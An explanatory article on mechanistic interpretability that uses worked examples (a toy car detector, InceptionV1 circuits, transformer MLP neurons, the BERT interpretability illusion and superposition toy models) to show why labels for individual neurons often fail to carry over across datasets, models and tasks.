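# Why findings about individual neurons are hard to generalise across neural networks and tasks

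## What a neuron computes and how its activity becomes a concept

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of small arithmetic units. The units in the layers between input and output are its neurons. For each input, a neuron produces one number, called its activation. Training automatically adjusts the numbers that determine each unit's arithmetic, using a very large set of examples, until the network's outputs are good. What each neuron responds to is a by-product of this process, not a programmer's choice. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the neurons in a trained network do.

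Researchers can measure everything a neuron does without knowing what its activity represents. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) points out that an artificial network, unlike most complex systems, is fully observable: a researcher can record every number inside it on any input, change any of them and run it again with little effort. But a neuron that outputs 0.5 on a photograph of a car may stand for cars, wheels, shiny surfaces or something for which nobody has a word. A label that fits a neuron on one collection of text may not fit it on other text, or may fit no neuron in a second network of the same design. Researchers have disagreed for years about how often labels fail in these ways.

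### A unit worked by hand

Take a unit that responds to cars. It has two inputs. The first, $x_1$, is 1 when earlier units have found wheels in the lower part of a picture and 0 otherwise; $x_2$ does the same for windows in the upper part. Each input has a weight, a number learned in training that sets how strongly one unit affects another, and here both weights are 1. The unit also has a bias, a learned number that enters the sum whatever the input is, here −1.5. The sum is

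$$z = 1\cdot x_1 + 1\cdot x_2 - 1.5$$

The unit then applies a nonlinearity, a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. A common one is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's activation.

| Wheels below | Windows above | Sum $z$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
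| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Weights and biases are the network's parameters, and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations change with every input.

With the ReLU, the unit computes a logical AND. Without it, the unit would output only the sums, and any number of layers built that way would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The bias determines how many of the parts must be present. At −0.5, wheels alone or windows alone would be enough, so the same two weights would compute an OR.

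Real inputs are rarely exactly 0 or 1. A photograph of a heap of tyres, with no windows, might raise the wheels input to 2. The sum is then 2 + 0 − 1.5, so the unit outputs 0.5, just as it does for a car, and the two cases can't be told apart from the activation alone. The three parameters also contain nothing specific to cars. If the same unit were connected to inputs for whiskers and fur, it would be a crude cat detector. Its meaning therefore depends on what the earlier units respond to, which in turn depends on the units before them.

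### Cars, cats and dogs in InceptionV1

The toy unit simplifies a real one in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied this network neuron by neuron in *Zoom In* (2020). Like the toy unit, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer and then applies a ReLU, but InceptionV1 applies every neuron at every position in the image. The connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of weights (5 by 5 in the paper's example) instead of one number.

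Early layers contain detectors for edges and lines. These feed curve detectors, each of which responds to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation. The weights here are interpretable. In the grid of weights that links an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation, positive weights lie along a curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation get negative weights. In later layers, curves feed detectors for circles, spirals and more complicated parts of objects. In a mid-to-late layer named mixed4c, detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies feed a car detector, whose weights are arranged so that it responds to windows near the top and wheels near the bottom.

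Olah and his co-authors use the word feature for a property of the input that the network represents, such as "there is a wheel here". A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The car circuit is very easy to interpret, but the next layer has no equally pure car neuron. The network spreads the car signal over several neurons that respond mostly to dogs. They call this superposition, meaning that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. They suspect that this saves neurons and does little harm because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture.

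Another unit, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues tested whether these share some visual quality by using feature visualization, which starts from noise and adjusts an image step by step to make one neuron's activation as high as possible. The images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, with no common element. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts like this is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons make the connections in a network harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relations between concepts, and nobody can read them separately.

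*Zoom In* also conjectures that similar features and circuits form across different networks and tasks, which is its most important claim for generalisation. If this is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look up the parts of each new model. The paper described its evidence in 2020 as anecdotal. It reported curve detectors in four image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), along with detectors for boundaries between finely and coarsely textured regions, and both kinds are low-level features. It also warned that neurons in two networks may have highly correlated activations but detect different things, such as fur and dog bodies. It presented its claims as deliberately speculative, alongside three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

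### Neurons in a language model

Large language models are transformers. They cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next one. For every token the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token itself. Each layer then adds two things to it. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron) does further work on each token by itself. The neurons are in the MLP blocks. If $\mathbf{r}^{(i)}$ is the stream after layer $i$, and $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ and $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$ are what that layer's attention heads and MLP block add, then

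$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)}$$

In the older GPT-2 models, to use the notation of Gurnee and colleagues, the MLP block computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream after a rescaling step, and $\sigma$ is GeLU, a smooth nonlinearity similar to ReLU. Neuron $j$ is one row of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}$ and one column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}$. It multiplies $\mathbf{x}$ by its input weights, adds its bias and applies the nonlinearity to get its activation $a_j = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^{j}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_j)$. Then it adds $a_j$ times its output weights to the residual stream. Researchers call these two steps reading and writing.

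The car example also works in a transformer, although no single weight joins the wheel detector directly to the car detector as in InceptionV1. Instead, a wheels neuron adds a vector $\mathbf{u}$ to the stream, a windows neuron adds another vector $\mathbf{v}$, and a neuron in a later layer may have input weights $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$ and bias −1.5. If $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ have length 1 and are perpendicular, the sums are the same as in the table. The effective connection between any two neurons in different layers is the product of the earlier one's output weights and the later one's input weights, even when many layers lie between them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this a virtual weight.

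The other contents of the stream change, and they all enter the same sum. If an unrelated neuron has added a vector whose dot product with $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$ is 0.6, then wheels without windows give 1 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 0.1, and the car neuron activates by mistake. Such overlap is hard to avoid, because a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal research note, describes the resulting unwanted connections as a central obstacle to moving from explaining one example to explaining the model in general.

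Newer models complicate the neuron itself. Llama, Gemma and OLMo use gated neurons, and Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, lay out what follows from the design. A gated neuron has two vectors of input weights in place of one, and it multiplies the results:

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

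Swish is another smooth relative of the ReLU. When the gate term is large, the activation takes the sign of the other term. The same neuron can therefore be strongly positive on one text, adding its output vector to the stream, and strongly negative on another, subtracting it. A list of the inputs with the highest activations shows only the positive cases. Swish also dips slightly below zero for mildly negative inputs, which reverses the activation's sign, and Gerstner and Schütze found neurons in which this small dip clearly matters. So there can be two or more right answers to what a neuron in a Llama model responds to, even without polysemanticity.

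### Directions and the privileged basis

The activations of all the neurons in one MLP block form a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.7 of neuron 12 plus 0.7 of neuron 90. A single neuron corresponds to the direction along its own axis. A feature may lie along any direction, so there needs to be a reason to start with individual neurons.

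The nonlinearity makes the choice of axes part of what the network computes. Suppose two neurons have sums of 1 and −1 before the ReLU, which turns them into (1, 0). If the axes are first turned by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates of roughly (1.41, 0). The ReLU leaves these unchanged, and turning the axes back gives (1, −1) instead. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a set of axes singled out in this way a privileged basis, and use the word neuron only for its members. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with single neurons but does not guarantee it, and they found that clean matches seem to be rare in large language models.

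The residual stream has no such step. Every layer reads it and writes to it through ordinary weighted sums, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights to match would give a model that behaves identically but has entirely different coordinates. In theory, then, no single coordinate should mean anything in particular, but in practice some stand out. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 stream coordinates in a 200-million-parameter model reached extreme values in a typical layer. They then trained versions with fixed random rotations between the stream's coordinates and those the layers computed in. These models performed just as well, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream. The researchers tentatively attribute them to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates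 one coordinate at a time.

The word "neuron" has not always meant the same thing in the literature. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, note that earlier work on circuits often treated the coordinates of the MLP block's output as its neurons. Those coordinates are in the residual stream, after the output weights, so each one mixes contributions from every neuron in the block. A poor result for them is therefore weak evidence about the units just after the nonlinearity.

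### What each way of examining a neuron can establish

The most common way to label a neuron also takes the least effort. A researcher runs a large collection of inputs through the network and looks for what the neuron's top-activating examples, the inputs that activate it most strongly, have in common. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the flaw in this method with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a neuron activates only on the dogs and the cat. The labels "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score, because both fit all three top pictures. The bear, monkey and flamingo could rule out "animal", since they are animals that don't activate the neuron, but the rater never sees them. The opposite check, which asks how many of the pictures that fit a label activate the neuron, accepts labels that are too narrow,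 so "dog", "cat" and "pet" all score perfectly. Only "pet" scores perfectly on a measure that counts both kinds of error. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested 18 scoring rules, and five passed both of their sanity checks. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) adds that a label can match the strongest activations and still be wrong about the weaker ones.

Even a label that survives all this describes only a correlation between inputs and activations. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might prepare the model to capitalise the next word or add one to a count of sentences, and the top-activating examples would look the same in both cases. It might also do nothing of consequence. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information a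 network represents from information it uses, and cite experiments in which language models encoded grammatical properties that their task did not require. They also cite work on image networks in which a unit's selectivity, meaning how much more strongly it responds to one category than to others, was a poor guide to its importance for the task.

Reading a neuron's weights avoids having to choose inputs. A researcher can multiply the neuron's output weights by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final stream into word predictions, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. High scores mark the tokens that the neuron makes more likely. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, observe that neurons known to stand for one concept tend to strongly affect a few tokens and have little effect on the rest, whereas most neurons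 mix several concepts. Without running the model on any text, their method nudges a neuron's weight vector towards nearby vectors that have this peaked pattern, sets aside the tokens it has found, and repeats the search 50 times. To check the results, they had a language model write 40 passages that fitted each recovered concept and 40 that did not. On average, the neuron responded reliably more to the matching passages for 46% to 71% of the concepts, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. This is good evidence that weights carry readable information, but a large share of the concepts failed the test, even though the team had picked layers whose weights align well with the vocabulary.

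Weights can also support broader claims. Gerstner and Schütze compared each neuron's input weights with its output weights in 12 models from six families. In all 12, neurons in the early-to-middle layers tend to add more of whatever they detect, while neurons towards the end tend to remove it. This pattern doesn't show which concepts any neuron handles. Weights also don't show how often a neuron activates, since that depends on what the rest of the network adds to the residual stream.

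Ablation tests what a network loses without a particular neuron. The researcher sets the neuron's activation to zero, or to its average over some dataset, and measures the change in the output. Zero may be a value that the neuron never takes in normal use, in which case the damage comes partly from the unusual value. Arora and colleagues use ablation to test whole circuits, setting everything outside the circuit to its average. They define a circuit as a small part of the network's computation that accounts for the network's behaviour on a particular task or dataset. This definition ties a circuit to a task more tightly than the 2020 definition did, and it allows the relevant neurons to differ between inputs.

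If the output changes after an ablation, the neuron is causally relevant on those inputs, but its function remains uncertain because the loss of several different functions could produce the same damage. An unchanged output does not establish that the neuron is irrelevant, because other parts of the network may compensate for its loss. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which later parts of a language model partly compensated for the loss of an attention head, by an amount that varied with the input. They compare this with a puzzling finding from neuroscience that zebra finches immediately stop singing properly when researchers briefly silence a certain brain region, but recover after permanent damage to it.

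Steering is a more specific test, because it starts from a prediction. The researcher multiplies the activations of chosen neurons by a factor $\alpha$ and checks whether the output changes as their supposed role implies. A factor of 1 changes nothing, and a factor of 0 is an ablation. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions of the type "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and varied one neuron in layer 23 between 0 and 2 times its normal activation. In most cases, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state. A neuron label deserves more trust if researchers can use it to predict an effect like this than if it only fits a list of examples. However, the test covers only 50 questions in one format. Multiplication also has no effect on inputs where the neuron's activation is zero, so this kind of steering can't show how activating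 the neuron would change the output on those inputs.

None of these methods is enough alone, and the best-supported labels rest on several. Olah and colleagues combined seven lines of evidence for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Among other things, they tested the detectors on artificial curves drawn at controlled angles, checked which later neurons use them, and wrote weights by hand that largely reproduced their behaviour. They still could not rule out that some other, rare input would also activate the neurons.

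That standard takes a lot of work to meet, and networks have many neurons. In 2023 OpenAI published automatic explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the GPT-2 series (*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, 2023). At five minutes a neuron, just reading the top-activating examples would take one person 25,600 hours, or about thirteen years of full-time work. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by present standards, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total, each with three weight vectors of 4,096 numbers (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The largest model in the same family has 126 layers of 53,248 neurons, or about 6.7 million in total.

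## One BERT neuron read with four sets of text

Researchers use BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, mainly to turn sentences into vectors for other programs rather than to write text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to label its neurons from the examples that activated them most. They first ran 164,246 questions from the website Quora through the model and sorted them by how strongly they activated neuron 221 in layer 12, the last layer. The top questions asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears mean. Anyone who saw only that list would probably label the neuron "questions about the meaning of songs".

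They then ran 58,645 Wikipedia sentences through the same model. The top sentences for neuron 221 now opened with a date. One was about talks in June 2006 over a new stadium for Everton football club, and another about an RAF pilot who rammed a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top ones described a character taking out an object, such as a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Each list suggests a clear label that doesn't fit the other two. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and found it in many other neurons.

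### Neurons compared with random directions

The full experiment added a fourth set of text, 203,736 randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences, which brought the total to 624,712 sentences. BERT puts a marker token in front of every input, and the team used that token's final-layer vector as a summary of the sentence. A "neuron" in this study is one of the vector's 768 coordinates, not a unit inside an MLP block.

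For comparison, the team drew random directions. Each is a list of 768 random weights, one for each neuron, and a sentence's score is the dot product of its vector with that list. If neurons are the natural units of meaning, a neuron's top-scoring sentences should have more in common than those of a random direction.

Two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences. A set was either the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction or ten sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not which kind of set it was. A pattern could be any property, such as a topic or a similar length, shared by at least three of the ten sentences.

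| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The gap between 80% and 14% is too large to be chance, so the top sentences do have something in common. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, and those patterns covered about as many of the ten sentences (6.9 on average, against 6.8 for neurons). Finding a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has a special role in the model. The patterns also changed with the text. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora, even after the team merged those with the same meaning.

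These are small samples. The 95% confidence interval for 20 out of 25 is about 61% to 91%, so the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point difference between neurons and random directions. The counts for the four corpora (five, eight, six and six) also add up to 25, which suggests that each of the 25 is one set of text from one corpus and that there were fewer than 25 different neurons.

### Why the label changes with the text

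Part of the explanation is that each corpus fills its own region of the space. In a simplified example, each vector has only two numbers, and the first is the neuron's activation. Song questions are at (0.9, 0.8) and dated sentences are at (0.9, −0.8), so they have the same activation but are far apart. If every Quora question has a second number near 0.8 and every Wikipedia sentence has one near −0.8, sorting by the first number brings up songs in one corpus and dates in the other. Neither list shows what the first number means in general.

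The real corpora do separate in this way. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict a sentence's corpus from its vector, and it was highly accurate. They also compared the top ten activations for each pair of corpora and found that the two ranges overlapped in 38% of cases. In those cases the competing patterns activate the neuron about equally strongly, so there is no good reason to treat one of them as the real meaning. Pooling the corpora before ranking is not a reliable fix, because in the other 62% of cases the top ten sentences would all come from one corpus and hide the other's pattern.

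Separate regions explain why the patterns differ. To explain why patterns appear at all, the team points to what they call local semantic coherence. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest out in any direction are often neighbours that share a topic. To test this, the researchers measured how similar the top ten sentences were to each other and how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. If the top ten are just a cluster, the two sets of similarities should match. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between them averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without (p = 0.0004). This supports the idea that clusters contribute, but both overlaps are tiny, and the test seems too weak to support the team's conclusion that the patterns come mainly from local clusters.

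A few odd sentences also appear in the top ten for many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, full of quotation marks, was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. The song questions at the top of neuron 221's list also contain quoted titles, so some of its apparent response to music may be a response to punctuation. But outliers can't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when the team left out the most distant 10% of questions.

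The last cause is annotator error. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 directions. Nobody knew which sets were random, so annotator error can't account for the gap between 80% and 14%, but some of the individual labels probably describe patterns that don't exist.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics. If the concept is global, there is a direction along which sentences about mathematics become more common from any starting point in the space. If it is dataset-level, there is also such a direction, but it works only inside the region that one corpus occupies. If it is local, sentences about mathematics form a cluster, and they do not keep becoming more common in any direction. In all three cases, the ten sentences that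 activate a neuron most strongly could be full of equations.

To tell them apart, the team looked at the whole range of activations. They sorted a corpus by one neuron's activation, cut it into five equal groups and counted how often a given word occurred in each. They recorded a trend if the count rose at every step or fell at every step. In the Quora questions, for example, "quick" gets steadily rarer as neuron 275's activation rises. Five counts can be ordered in 120 ways, two of which rise or fall at every step, so chance would produce a trend 1.7% of the time. The team used 915 tokens that appear at least 100 times in every corpus.

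| Corpora in which the trend must hold | Share of neuron–word pairs |
|---|---|
| One | 22.7% to 29.6%, depending on the corpus |
| Two | 7.4% to 10.9% |
| Three | 3.0% to 4.2% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Only about 7% of the trends in a typical corpus hold in all four, but this is still much more than chance would produce. In 1.6% of pairs, the word becomes steadily more common in all four corpora or steadily rarer in all four. That figure would be below 0.1% if the trends in different corpora were unrelated. So BERT does seem to have some global directions.

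The double quotation mark has the most trends that hold in all four corpora, with 125 neurons, followed by "can", with 120. Most of the other top tokens are also common words, such as "is", "was" and "that". These tokens are nothing like the topics that annotators wrote down, partly because the method counts only words that are common in novels, Quora questions and Wikipedia. The two Wikipedia corpora share more trends than any other pair, so a label will look more general than it is if researchers check it only on similar text.

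Oikarinen and colleagues advise testing an explanation of a neuron on different data from the data used to write it. This is sensible but may not be enough here. A new batch of Quora questions would count as different data, and neuron 221 would probably look like a song detector again. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. *NeuronScope* (2026) does something similar, collecting strongly activating passages from both chat logs and web text for neurons in three newer models.

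### Does the illusion extend to MLP neurons?

Later work often treats the BERT result as a finding about MLP neurons. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023) includes it in a survey of those neurons and concludes that what they encode depends on the input dataset. But the 768 coordinates are BERT's counterpart of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so in theory neurons and random directions should give similar results, as they did. The experiment doesn't show whether MLP neurons, which do have a privileged basis, would do better than random directions.

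Other studies also suggest that many MLP neurons are hard to label. In *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. They found a plausible label for only about 35% of neurons in ordinary transformers. This figure is not directly comparable with BERT's 80%, because a label had to fit at least 80% of the strongest activations, rather than three sentences in ten as in the BERT study. The team later became more pessimistic about their measure because it covers only strong activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports something similar for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, where MLP neurons in a random sample of 50 typically responded to several unrelated contexts.

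Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found a clear case of the illusion in an MLP neuron. They studied Pythia, a family of open language models, and looked for neurons that respond to two-word phrases such as "prime factors" but not to either word in other pairs. Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a much wider range of text they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For one neuron in the smallest model, the amount of text also mattered. When the researchers went from 300 million tokens to 10 billion from the same collection, 16 of the top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe", a pattern the smaller sample had not suggested.

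The same study has the best counterexamples. One neuron responds to French text, and another responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Gurnee and colleagues recorded activations across many kinds of text and then ablated such neurons. Ablating the French neuron in the smallest model raised its prediction error on French by 8% on average, while its error on other text barely changed. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, removing one neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. These labels stayed accurate across contexts far better than "song meanings" did. The researchers still don't claim that the neurons have a single meaning, because a random sample of text could easily miss a very rare second one.

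Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that the illusion may not affect another group of MLP neurons, which they call next-token neurons. Each has output weights that closely match the model's vector for one token, so activating the neuron makes that token more likely. One neuron in GPT-2 Large promotes "number" both after "peaked at", where a chart position follows, and after "passport", so the label "promotes 'number'" fits both contexts. Neo and colleagues took their prompts from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. Of the 50 sets of top prompts they checked, 46 drew on three or more of those datasets and none on just one.

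This reply is reasonable but limited. The label comes from the neuron's weights, which stay the same whatever text a researcher chooses. But it describes the neuron's effect on the output, while the BERT annotators were trying to find out what makes the neuron activate. Neo and colleagues looked only at the strongest activations and did not compare separate corpora. They acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

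The closest thing to a repeat of the BERT experiment on newer models is *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026), a study of medical search. It also uses one vector per passage, but instead of labelling the vector's coordinates, Bouchacourt and Brison train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few units from a larger learned set. They describe those units using one medical corpus, test the descriptions on five others, and report that the descriptions carry over. This is encouraging, although all six corpora are medical and so differ less than novels and Quora questions do.

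For MLP neurons in a recent model, the evidence is more mixed. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, looked for neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B that predict whether it will answer a question wrongly. They trained a separate classifier on each of three sets of questions, using as few of the model's 348,160 neurons as possible. The classifiers used ten neurons for general trivia, eight for biomedical questions and four for questions people had typed into a search engine. The trivia and biomedical lists shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but no neuron was on all three lists. Even so, every classifier did better than chance on the other two sets of questions. The likely reason is that many neurons carry nearly the same signal. Of the 22 selected, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that was not selected, so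 a slightly different set of questions could easily have produced a different list.

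## Three concepts stored in two neurons

A network with more concepts to store than neurons would have to give some neurons several meanings. Olah and colleagues suspected this was happening in InceptionV1 in 2020, when they found its car signal spread over neurons that respond mostly to dogs. They could not check, because nobody has a full list of the features in a network of that size. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues instead trained tiny networks on features they had made up, so they knew every feature the networks had to store.

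### Dropping a feature or making it share

The input is a list $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ hidden units, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}^{T}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}^{T}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

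Column $i$ of $\mathbf{W}$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the hidden units. $\mathbf{W}^{T}\mathbf{W}$ is a table of the overlaps (dot products) between these directions. A perfect copy would need ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which is impossible when there are more features than hidden units. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature's error multiplied by its importance $I_i$:

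$$L = \sum_{\mathbf{x}} \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2$$

Each feature gets its own dimension, shares one with other features, or is not represented in the hidden units. The smallest case has two features and one hidden unit. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses features that are either 0 or 1, each active with probability $p$. If the features share the unit with weights 1 and −1, a positive value means the first feature is active and a negative value means the second is. This fails only when both are active, because they cancel out and the network outputs zero for both.

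Suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance $I$. Sharing then costs $(1+I)p^2$ on average, and dropping the second feature costs $Ip$, so sharing is better than dropping it when

$$p < \frac{I}{1+I}$$

If the features are equally important, sharing is better when they are active less than half the time. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only when they are active less than about 9% of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this shape across a grid of sparsities and importances and found the same three outcomes, with abrupt boundaries between them. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a similar toy model and treats its dimensions as a limited resource divided among the features. The most important features get a whole dimension each, the least important get nothing, and those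 in between can get a fraction.

A network needs the ReLU at its output to store more features than it has hidden units. Without it, every overlap adds error, and a network does best by keeping only the $m$ most important features. In a test with 20 features and five hidden units, networks without the ReLU kept the five most important features at every level of sparsity. Networks with the ReLU also kept only those five when features were always active, but stored more as features became rarer.

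### Three features at 120 degrees

Three equally important and equally rare features in two hidden units form an equilateral triangle. With the bias set to zero, the three directions are the columns of $\mathbf{W}$:

$$\mathbf{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{W}^{T}\mathbf{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

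| Input features | Hidden units | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0.35) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, because the ReLU removes the −0.5 overlaps. When two features are active together at full strength, each is recovered at half strength. If one is less than half as strong as the other, the weaker one is output as zero. Three equally active features leave the hidden units at zero, just as an empty input does. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder could therefore recover them. The arrangement works well only if features rarely occur together.

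Neither hidden unit alone is enough to identify which feature is present. The first unit outputs −0.5 for both the second and third features. The second unit distinguishes those two, but it outputs 0 both for the first feature and when no feature is present.

The overlaps are this large because three directions share only two dimensions. For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, is at least $\sqrt{(d-m)/(m(d-1))}$. For three directions in two dimensions, this minimum is 0.5, so no arrangement can have a smaller largest overlap than the triangle. For 40,960 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the minimum is only about 0.015. A large model could therefore store many more features than it has dimensions with much less interference per pair, although the small errors add up when many features are active.

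### The same network after a rotation

Now turn all three directions by 30 degrees. If $\mathbf{O}$ is the rotation, the new weights are $\mathbf{O}\mathbf{W}$, and the overlaps are

$$(\mathbf{O}\mathbf{W})^{T}(\mathbf{O}\mathbf{W}) = \mathbf{W}^{T}\mathbf{O}^{T}\mathbf{O}\mathbf{W} = \mathbf{W}^{T}\mathbf{W}$$

The output depends only on $\mathbf{W}^{T}\mathbf{W}$ and the bias, so the rotated network gives the same output on every possible input. Its hidden units are different:

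| Active feature | Unit 1 before | Unit 2 before | Unit 1 after | Unit 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Second | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Third | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | −1 |

Before the rotation, unit 1 could not separate the second feature from the third. After it, unit 1 can, but unit 2 can't separate the first from the second. A correct description of unit 1 in one network is therefore wrong for unit 1 in the other, even though the networks do exactly the same thing. Correlation could easily hide this difference, since the old and new versions of unit 1 have a correlation of 0.87 if the three features are equally common and only one is active at a time.

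These hidden units have no privileged basis, so they are more like the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream, or the 768 BERT coordinates, than like MLP neurons.

### Why neurons still mix features

With a ReLU on the hidden units, rotating the features changes the function the network computes, so training can favour one orientation over another. In the original orientation, the three features now produce activations of (1, 0), (0, 0.87) and (0, 0), so the first two have a unit each and the third is lost. After the 30-degree turn, they produce (0.87, 0.5), (0, 0.5) and (0, 0), and the network reconstructs the second feature as a quarter of itself plus a quarter of the first.

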